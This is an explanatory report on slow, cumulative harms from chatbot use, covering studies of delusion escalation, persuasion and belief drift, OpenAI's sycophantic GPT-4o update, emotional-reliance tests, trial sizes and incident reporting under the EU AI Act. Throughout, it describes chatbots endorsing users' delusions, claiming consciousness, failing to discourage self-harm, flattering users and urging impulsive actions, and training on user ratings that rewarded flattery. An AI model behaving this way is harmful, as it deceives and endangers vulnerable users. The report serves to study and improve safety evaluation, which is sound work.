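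GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. The version tested was the original from May 2024, which predates the update that made the model notoriously sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer, intervening more as the history grew. A test without history would have understated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of these two models.

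The study used one invented user with one delusion, and nearly all of its results rest on a single reply to each message. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts, usually about 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions. After each user message, a newer model wrote the next reply, and a language model judged it.

The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 86.2% of the replies scored for it. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it did so in 50.3% of replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Part of the drop from 86.2% to 50.3% occurred because the team had deliberately picked excerpts in which the original replies were harmful. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is better evidence of improvement. Newer models from other companies did not always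 do well, and one version of Grok 4.20 still behaved this way in about 70% of replies.

Longer message histories made several problems worse. When researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after users expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, after the researchers accounted for how delusional the chatbot's earlier messages were.

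Neither study measured what anyone believed afterwards. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so a better reply could not change what the user said next. *AI Psychosis* (2026), however, examined how conversations continued. When the AI adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user's language was, the escalation was much weaker.

### Reported cases of "AI psychosis"

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that the AI is the cause. Nicholls and colleagues say that most reported cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought. They think the popular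 name overstates the clinical picture and call the core phenomenon "AI-associated delusions".

In one of the best-known cases, an accountant started using a chatbot for office work. Chandra and colleagues recount that he had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. The chatbot's role looks serious, but he was already taking ketamine, which can itself distort perception.

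Larger collections of cases exist, but their evidence is weak. A team led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, examined 17 cases and found that chatbots could act as what he called "a sort of echo chamber for one" (Scientific American, *Truth, Romance and the Divine*). The people involved fell into three groups: those who believed they had uncovered a hidden truth or had a spiritual mission, those who thought the AI was conscious or godlike, and those who fell in love with it. The team took all 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025), and journalists are more likely to write about dramatic cases than typical ones.

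Moore and colleagues describe two studies that draw on clinical sources. One reports on a single patient, and the other searched a large set of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. These counts may overlap because the same person may appear in the news, join a support group and see a psychiatrist.

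Some of the people had earlier psychotic or mood disorders, used stimulants, slept too little or were isolated, while others had no psychiatric history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that an unusually high share of cases are first episodes of psychosis. Chatbots may trigger the illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or people who would have had a first episode anyway may start talking to a chatbot more in the early stages of the illness.

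None of these collections includes the number of people among whom the cases arose, so they cannot give a rate. OpenAI does give a rate, and estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people a week. But the estimate counts signs in conversations and includes people who were already ill. Without a rate for similar people who don't use chatbots, it can't show whether ChatGPT adds to the problem.

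New technologies have also long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Unlike a radio or television, a chatbot replies to the person and can add details to the delusion, which makes a causal role more plausible, though the case reports cannot show how large that role is.

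### Persuasion in one conversation and over many

For ordinary political beliefs, researchers can assign people to conversations at random, and the effect of one conversation is now well documented. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after an AI argued with them for an average of nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points more than reading a message it had written, or 41% more, which implies a total shift of about 10 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

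*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) surveyed 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months after one conversation. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, while human persuaders' effects were no longer detectable. In a separate study of charitable giving, an AI's influence on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

A developer could measure this kind of persuasion before release by recruiting volunteers for one conversation and a follow-up survey. Belief drift also depends on what happens when the next conversation comes before the effect of the last has faded. If each conversation moves someone by d points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one, the shift approaches

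d / (1 − r)

Suppose that d is 10 and 40% of a shift survives for a month. One conversation a month would eventually move someone by about 17 points, and one a week by about 52. One a day would move them by over 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so later conversations must at some stage add less than the first. An experiment with a single conversation can't show when that happens or how much less they add.

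Few experiments have measured beliefs over several sessions. In one, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks. Participants kept the same topic and model, and after each session they rated how much their opinion had changed. The data could show whether later conversations still change people's opinions, but the study had no group without AI, and the 770 were less than a third of the 2,644 people who registered. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies and encouraged participants to argue back, so the conversations were quite unlike those with an AI that flatters its users.

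The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is closer to a test of drift. Belief in AI consciousness rose with relationship-seeking chatbots, but the trial varied the chatbot's warmth, not whether it endorsed a false idea. A direct test would randomly assign people to an agreeable or an impartial chatbot for months and track their beliefs about a question with a known answer. Researchers could do this safely with a harmless belief, such as how good a participant's business plan is, if independent judges rated the plan first.

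Persuasion can also move beliefs towards the evidence. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who talked to an impartial chatbot usually became more confident of the truth. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one AI conversation that challenged partisans' expectations of the other side reduced polarisation, but the improvement did not last. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people who argued for their own side with an AI immediately softened towards their opponents. Those who had to argue for the other side may have gained more lasting understanding, but the follow-up sample was too small to be sure.

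Researchers arranged these corrective conversations. Outside a study, people choose their chatbot and what to ask it, and those whose beliefs are already drifting may prefer one that agrees with them. The researchers who tested partisan expectations suspect that people with entrenched beliefs would rarely seek out a conversation that challenges them. They also expect lasting change to take repeated conversations.

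## Why tests before release miss cumulative harm

If lasting changes in belief take repeated conversations, a test that ends after one conversation is unlikely to find them. The same may be true of dependence and loss of skill. The case that release tests miss cumulative harm rests on four premises:

1. A release test scores a single reply or a short conversation.
2. Cumulative harm is a change in a person, and the text of the conversations may not show it.
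3. The change takes longer than the test.
4. Test users are scripted or average, while the risk is concentrated in some people.

If all four are true, a model can pass every test and still harm people over a year of use. The weaknesses they describe are separate, so fixing one may leave the others. For example, a developer who makes test conversations longer still has only text to examine.

Much of this argument comes from *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which has one author at OpenAI. Its main example, a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months, is hypothetical, so the argument depends on how well its premises describe real tests.

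### Replies, conversations and months of use

Ibrahim and colleagues found that most safety evaluations scored answers to single prompts. Tests with several turns usually assumed that the user was trying to make the model misbehave. Someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot isn't attacking it and may never ask for anything that breaks a rule.

This description is now partly out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported tests of GPT-6 Astra in which simulated users held extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users react to what the model says, so conversations can go in different directions. The grader checks every reply from the model, whereas OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last one. The score is the share of replies that break no policy. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three topics.

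The same pass rate can result from very different patterns of failure. Suppose 98% of messages pass and each conversation has 20 messages. If failures are independent, about a third of conversations contain at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). If failures cluster, one conversation in 50 could fail on every message while the rest are fine. The score is 98% in both cases, but the second pattern is probably worse for the people it affects.

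OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

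Testers can easily miss this problem if they sample conversations at random, because most conversations are short. But the failure happens within one session, so they can find it by running longer sessions.

A chatbot could harm someone over a hundred short conversations even if its safeguards never weaken. In August 2025 OpenAI was researching how to make a model respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. Astra's feature for combining warning signs across conversations helps the model recognise a person who is already in danger, but it doesn't test whether months of use caused that danger. Developers test more than short exchanges, but the tests in the Astra card still cover conversations rather than months of use.

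### What the emotional reliance score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A test for hateful text can be valid without involving any users, because the text itself is harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that manipulation and dependence differ in this respect. A grader can identify a manipulative sentence without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision.

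OpenAI, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would add a test of emotional reliance to its standard checks for future models. The test consists of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which the user shows signs of emotional reliance. As in the self-harm test described earlier, the score is the share of replies in which a grading model finds no breach of policy, here OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI scored the August 2025 version of its default model at 0.507 and the October version at 0.976.

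Failures on these cases fell roughly twentyfold, from 49.3% to 2.4%. The cases were deliberately hard, so the earlier figure does not mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to lonely people used to be harmful.

Other measures also improved, though by less. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians judged 507 replies and found 42% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model than the one in the automated comparison. The clinicians agreed with each other in only 71% to 77% of cases across emotional reliance, suicide and other mental health topics, so the right answer is sometimes disputed.

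None of these figures measures whether users became less dependent. OpenAI uses its written guidelines both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score is good evidence that the model learned the guidelines, but not that following them prevents dependence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to an AI to talking to real people. The improved model is friendly, says it is there to add to the good things people give the user, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. This reply would pass whether the user then called a friend or decided that the chatbot was more considerate than their friends and came back the next evening.

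A test of a model's text could still predict harm if researchers had already established how such text affects users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest establishing this through experiments on people. Once a pattern in a model's replies reliably predicts a change in users, developers can test for the pattern alone, which costs much less than repeating the experiments.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues illustrates why experiments have to come before test design. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a test that assumed the warmest chatbot creates the most attachment would have ranked the versions wrongly. OpenAI's addendum reports no comparable experimental evidence for its reliance score. The score is still useful because a model that encourages people to give up their friends should fail a release test, but a pass is only weak evidence that long-term use is safe.

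### How many people and how long

Suppose a developer wanted to measure people instead of text. It could randomly assign volunteers to a new model or to some alternative and compare them six months later. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect and on the power of the trial, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 80% power and the usual 5% limit for significance, each group needs about

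n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance limit and the 0.84 from the power. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect size (d) | People per group | If a third drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 590 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,355 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 9,420 |

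An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the three-week sycophancy trial. Even an effect of 0.05 could matter for a product with a billion users. If well-being follows a bell curve and the lowest 5% of users need help, a drop of 0.05 standard deviations would raise the share who need help to about 5.5%, or roughly five million more people.

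People in the control group may use AI without permission, as about a quarter did in a pilot study by Shen and Tamkin. If this reduces the difference between the groups by a quarter, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.15, and the trial needs 698 people per group instead of 393.

These are large trials, but a big developer could probably afford them. Even the largest, with 6,280 people in each group, would cost about $7.5 million if every participant received $100 a month for six months. Their length is the harder problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol 77 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that, a total of 182 days. A six-month trial that began the day GPT-5.4 came out would have ended at about the time of Astra's release, when the model in the trial was three releases behind.

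The models people use often change before a long study can finish. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and its GPT-5.6 models in August. Its list of releases after Astra includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Comparing published scores doesn't replace a long study, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test sets, and warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

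A developer could shorten the trial by recruiting more people, but only up to a point. If an effect grows steadily to 0.2 over six months, it is only about 0.033 after one month. Detecting an effect that small takes 36 times as many people, or about 14,000 per group. Detecting it after one week would take about 265,000 per group. A company with a billion users might manage to recruit that many, but it would have to measure their lives outside the chatbot as well as their clicks. Many effects also don't grow steadily. In the earlier example, the physics enthusiast's belief barely moved at first and rose steeply later. Among Replika users, the early rise in social needs disappeared by the end of the trial, so a shorter study would have wrongly suggested a lasting effect.

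The premise that harmful changes take longer to appear than a release test lasts is strong, but companies could still learn about these changes if they didn't confine testing to the period before each release. A finding about an old model can still apply to its successor if both behave the same way. For example, if practising mathematics with a chatbot that supplies answers harms learning, the harm probably doesn't depend on the model's version. Developers could therefore run trials continuously and use the results for later releases, instead of holding back every new model for six months.

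### A minority at high risk

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone becomes very slightly worse off, or that one person in 20 loses a full standard deviation, which is a severe harm, and nobody else changes. A trial of the general public would need 6,280 people per group to detect the effect in either case. If researchers could recruit only the vulnerable people, fewer than 20 per group would be enough. But they would have to know in advance who is vulnerable, and it would be hard to justify giving a chatbot to people they expected it to harm.

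OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Like the company's estimate for psychosis, this counts signs in conversations and is not a rate of harm. Among a billion users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people, but a trial with 12,560 participants who resembled ChatGPT's users would include only about 19 such people. Those 19 would be split between the trial's two groups, which is too few to tell whether the model affected them differently.

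Ibrahim and colleagues criticise evaluations that assume a single "universal" user. People differ in age, expertise and state of mind, and models adapt to them. The team cites research in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user seemed to be. A model's score with one scripted user may not apply to another.

Developers have responded to part of this criticism. Transluce's test simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania rather than average users. OpenAI tested Astra separately for users under 18, with stricter rules on emotional reliance. Under these rules, the model should not present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships or take part in romantic role-play with them.

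A test script can describe a user who is already dependent on the AI, but this doesn't test how they became dependent. The developer also has to decide in advance who might be at risk. A test designed for people with a psychiatric diagnosis would not cover some of the people in reported cases of AI-associated delusions, because they had no psychiatric history.

### Models that please people at first

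Release tests measure the results of training, and some training data also misses long-term effects. During reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores reflect what people liked, and people usually give a thumbs-up within seconds, before they know whether the advice was any good.

The best-known failure of release testing to catch sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

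Suppose, for example, that the main score takes one point off a flattering reply and user ratings add 1.5 points. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the reply loses 0.25 points overall (0.7 × −1 + 0.3 × 1.5). If they make up 45%, it gains 0.125 points, so training rewards flattery even though the main score still has most of the weight.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Automated tests measured the model's abilities and behaviour. Safety tests mainly measured whether it would help malicious users, but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether it felt right. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version.

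The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that it was behaving badly, and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

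This case is weaker evidence for the argument than it may seem. A tester can detect sycophancy in a single reply, so OpenAI could probably have caught the problem with a simple test that it didn't run. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. The episode also lasted only a few days, and OpenAI did not report measuring whether anyone's beliefs or relationships had changed.

The A/B test is more revealing because it involved real people and still gave the wrong result. It measured whether users liked the new version and how they used it. If a version makes some people dependent, they use it more, which can look like success. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that AI developers generally see engagement as a good thing. An A/B test could run for a year and still miss dependence if it measured only ratings and usage.

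OpenAI conceded in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with people who tire of flattery, as many participants tired of the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. It would help less with a lonely person who is grateful for the chatbot every evening and may still be satisfied after a year.

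Small biases can also build up in the model itself. Before this update, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. If each comparison between versions slightly favours the more agreeable one, the model could become much more agreeable over several updates, even if no single update looks like a problem. OpenAI has not reported that this happened, but comparing each version only with the one before it could easily miss it.

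### How little the field has looked

Some of these gaps are hard to close, but others may remain because few people have worked on them. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers published in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and 10 concerned threats to cognition and mental health, including two on addiction.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words. But even if this one found only one in ten relevant papers, the true total would be about 100, or less than 5% of the safety papers. The survey's larger omission is research published elsewhere, such as the colonoscopy studies in medical journals and much of the work on companionship, which comes from psychology. The survey so understates how much is known about cumulative harm, but it is a fair indication of what the researchers most likely to design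 release tests work on.

Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched technical reports and system cards from 2022 to 2025 for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. They counted a topic if a company discussed it, tested for it or intended to reduce it. Discrimination and harmful content appeared early on, and weapons and cybersecurity received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention. The search ended before OpenAI published its simulated conversations about emotional reliance with Astra.

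Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for this neglect, though they say the list relies heavily on their own perception. Companies have to comply with laws on discrimination and illegal content, and they have commercial reasons to make their products seem trustworthy and comfortable to use. A dangerous or hateful reply is also easy to identify and label, while a loss of skill is not. Academics need to publish, which favours problems that already have data sets, and they often follow the industry's priorities. The point about labelling seems the most persuasive, because it also explains why independent researchers with no product to sell have neglected the subject.

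A developer can write the policies and prompts for a test of emotional reliance in a few weeks, but finding out whether the test predicts anything requires following people for months. Few AI researchers are used to running studies with human data. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a count in which only about 9% of papers at two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 used such data.

### Can slow harms wait until after release?

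Defenders of the present system reasonably reply that only sudden, irreversible harms should be grounds for blocking a release. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill thousands of people before its developer can react, so the developer has to catch the danger before release. If a model slowly makes people worse at writing, there is time to notice and fix it. OpenAI makes a related point about the GPT-4o update, saying that for subtle issues such as changes in tone, "real-world use helps us spot problems".

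A long trial before every release could also delay improvements that reduce cumulative harm. The October 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model failed the emotional reliance test about a twentieth as often as the August version. If OpenAI had held it back for a six-month trial, people would have kept using the August version until April 2026.

How much harm remains after a correction depends on how fast it builds up, how long people are exposed and how far they recover:

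lasting harm = harm per month × (months to notice + months to fix) × share not recovered

Suppose using a model lowers people's writing skill by one point per month. If the developer notices and fixes the problem within four days, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, users lose about 0.13 points, even if they never recover. If the developer takes 18 months to notice the problem and two more to fix it, and users recover half of what they lost, the lasting loss is 10 points. If nobody is measuring writing skill, there is no reason to expect the loss to stop.

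The reply is therefore strong when someone is watching for the harm and people can recover from it. The colonoscopy studies may describe such a case, since the Polish centres could compare their doctors with their earlier results and the experienced Norwegians showed no clear lasting loss. A hospital that regularly tested how well its doctors worked without AI could find a decline and respond to it, so banning the software for years because of that risk would make little sense.

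The GPT-4o update is a poor model for slow harms because it changed the chatbot's behaviour abruptly, so OpenAI could see the problem in early usage and user feedback within days. If the same change had arrived in small steps over a year, users would have had no sudden change to complain about. And if it had slowly made them more certain of false beliefs, many would have been pleased with it.

Some slow harms also can't be undone. A student who lets a chatbot do their schoolwork for three years can study later, but won't get those years back. A friendship may not recover after long neglect. When months of conversations leave someone more vulnerable and one last reply contributes to their suicide, no later update to the chatbot can help them.

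*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new data, identifies a kind of failure that weakens people's ability to notice and correct errors. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how routine success can make people rely on a system more than it deserves, while serious failures are too rare to make them cautious again. This overreliance may become visible only in an important case.

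The plan to correct harms later depends on someone recognising them. The Turkish students who learned less with a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned. The reviewer in the earlier example made a system's output worse once their skill had declined. If an organisation lets its experts lose their skills and trains no new experts, it may have nobody left who can tell that the system is failing. People who depend on a chatbot may also resist its withdrawal at the time when it would help them most.

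Developers can check for sycophancy and encouragement of dependence before release, because those tests take days and can stop an obviously bad model. They can then release a model that passes while longer studies continue, so every model doesn't have to wait for a six-month trial. But correction after release works only if those studies exist and the developer has decided beforehand which results would make it change or withdraw the model. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' warnings, partly because it had no agreed measure of sycophancy that could have outweighed users' approval.

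## Why incident reports miss cumulative harm

A developer that plans to correct slow harms after release currently relies mostly on reports of specific events to find them. For a report to be filed, something has to happen at a particular time, somebody has to recognise it as harm and suspect an AI system, and the harm has to be serious enough for whoever collects the reports. A break-in by an AI agent can meet all these conditions within days, but a slow harm can fail to meet any one of them and go unreported.

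### What has to happen before anyone files a report

The Polish colonoscopy study shows how a real loss could occur without any event to report. If AI caused the whole fall in detection there, doctors found no growth in about 39 of 648 examinations (6.0%) where they would previously have found one. None of those patients could have known, because a missed growth and a healthy bowel produce the same result on the day. A few of them might develop cancer years later, but nobody could tell from the date of diagnosis when or why the harm began.

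Even when there is an event, somebody has to recognize it as harm. In belief drift, the harmed person is the least able to do so, because someone who has become certain of a false theory believes they have made a discovery. Other people sometimes notice first. Anderson and colleagues describe accounts from families who watched weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal, lost sleep and grandiosity, which sometimes ended in a call to emergency services. But someone who has drifted away from friends and family may have nobody left to make that call, so the worst cases of isolation may be among the least likely to be reported.

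The next step is to suspect the AI system. In 2025, doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning, now a very rare condition. He had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. The doctors learned of a possible link to AI only because he told them he had consulted ChatGPT. His illness was so unusual that they had reason to look for an explanation. A doctor who sees a depressed patient has no such reason to ask about chatbots, because a divorce or a debt may seem to explain the depression and may in fact be the cause.

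A user who suspects that a chatbot has caused harm can still have trouble reporting it. If the form asks for the harmful reply, there may be no single reply to paste in. Li and colleagues recommend letting users describe a sequence of conversations without having to pick out "one offending sentence".

Finally, a harm has to be severe to be reported. Using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks left people slightly less satisfied with their real social contact than using a neutral one did, but no authority would record that as an incident. Reporting rules usually apply the severity threshold to each case separately, so a small loss can affect a million people without anyone having to report it.

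Many harms that pass all these steps still go unreported. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors have an established system for reporting side effects and some training in how to use it, but most chatbot users have neither.

### An illustration with depression

Even with better forms and more diligent users, incident reports would miss a harm that is a small increase in a common illness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million users, that 8% of them would have a depressive episode in a given year without using it, and that using it raises this to 8.4%. Suppose also that its bad advice raises cases of bromide poisoning among the same users from one a year to 20.

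| | Depression | Bromide poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per year without the chatbot | 800,000 | 1 |
| Cases per year with the chatbot | 840,000 | 20 |
| Extra cases | 40,000 | 19 |
| Relative risk | 1.05 | 20 |
| Extra cases as a share of all cases | 4.8% | 95% |

The chatbot makes 40,000 more people depressed, but more than 95% of the depressed users would have been depressed without it. An investigator who picked a depressed user at random would probably conclude, correctly, that the chatbot was not the cause. The 19 extra poisonings are a far smaller problem but much easier to find.

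The last row of the table is the attributable fraction. If RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, then

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

If the relative risk from exposure is RR, then for every case that would have happened anyway, there are RR cases in total, of which RR − 1 are extra. Extra cases make up exactly half the total when RR is 2, and more than half only when exposure more than doubles the risk. Some American courts use this threshold when deciding whether a product "more likely than not" caused a person's illness.

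Strictly, the attributable fraction reflects only the net change in the number of cases, not the probability that the product caused an individual case. Suppose that the chatbot causes 100,000 depressive episodes and prevents 60,000 others by keeping people company. The net increase is still 40,000, but the chatbot has caused 100,000 of the 840,000 episodes, or about 12%. The fraction also leaves out people who would have become depressed later that year anyway, but became depressed sooner or more severely because of the chatbot.

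An average can also hide a group in which the link is strong. If all 40,000 extra cases occur among 100,000 especially vulnerable users, that group has 48,000 cases instead of 8,000. Its relative risk is 6 and its attributable fraction is 83%. An investigator who knew which users belonged to the group would be right to suspect the chatbot in most of their cases. But investigators are unlikely to identify the group from reports alone, because reports don't show how many similar people used the chatbot and stayed well.

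Counting reports doesn't help much either. Suppose one in 1,000 depressed users blames the chatbot and reports it, whether or not it is responsible. A harmless chatbot would then produce 800 reports a year and the harmful one 840. If a newspaper story doubled people's willingness to report, the harmless chatbot would produce 1,600. The number of reports would depend far more on publicity than on the harm.

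### What drug regulators learned from rofecoxib

Medicine has had this problem for decades. Drug regulators collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients or companies describe a suspected side effect. These reports work best for distinctive, uncommon reactions that come soon after a dose. For example, a rotavirus vaccine came into use in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Health officials recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

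With larger numbers of reports, regulators can compare proportions. If liver failure appears in 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is 4. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a widely used rule that a signal needs at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. In the depression example, the ratio would be only about 1.05 even if reports reflected the true risk perfectly. A regulator could lower the threshold, but then small differences in who reports what would cause constant false alarms.

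Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows what it takes to detect a rise in the rate of a common illness. It went on sale in the United States in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Many patients were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one could blame smoking, high blood pressure or bad luck.

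The first strong warning came from a randomised trial called VIGOR, which Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. But nobody took a placebo, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The trials that compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, or a sycophantic one with a neutral one, have the same weakness.

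A trial called APPROVe finally demonstrated the risk, although its main purpose was to test whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths. Its 2,586 participants took either rofecoxib or a placebo. Those on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after its approval, and Bresalier and colleagues published the results the following year.

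The relative risk was 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), which gives an attributable fraction of 48%. So even in the trial that ended the drug's sale, slightly more than half of the events in the rofecoxib group would probably have happened without the drug. A doctor with 100 such patients on rofecoxib would have seen about three events every two years instead of three every four years, a difference too small for one doctor to notice. Across the United States, Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005, the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

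Rofecoxib is a precedent for harm that is hard to detect, but not necessarily for harm that builds up. In the original report of APPROVe, the extra risk began after about 18 months, but the journal later corrected the analysis behind that claim, and the risk may have begun much earlier. The comparison is also discouraging for AI, because drug companies must run trials in people before they can sell a product, and those trials routinely record heart attacks. Merck was running APPROVe in the hope of finding a new use for its drug. AI developers have no general duty to run randomised trials on their users' health, and a company that wants to show that its chatbot improves productivity has little reason to measure depression as well.

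### What the law counts as an incident

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death, serious harm to a person's health, and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

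This wording does not exclude slow harm outright. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as one purpose of reporting. The guidance counts a serious psychological disease as serious harm to health if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning, so a severe depression would qualify.

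The other parts of the definition are harder to meet. The Act doesn't say what an "incident" is. The draft guidance describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. A chatbot that keeps a lonely person company every evening is doing what its developer intended, so any resulting harm may not involve an incident. The guidance also treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or if this is reasonably likely or more probable than not. In the depression example, a provider could examine each of the 840,000 cases, find that the chatbot probably did not cause it, and report none of them while following the guidance in good faith.

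The rules for high-risk systems also leave out most chatbots. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists eight areas of use that can make an AI system high-risk, including education, employment and law enforcement but not companionship. Systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. For those devices, *Article 73* limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental rights, so if doctors lost skill while using a hospital's detection software, the AI Act would not require a report. The EU has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

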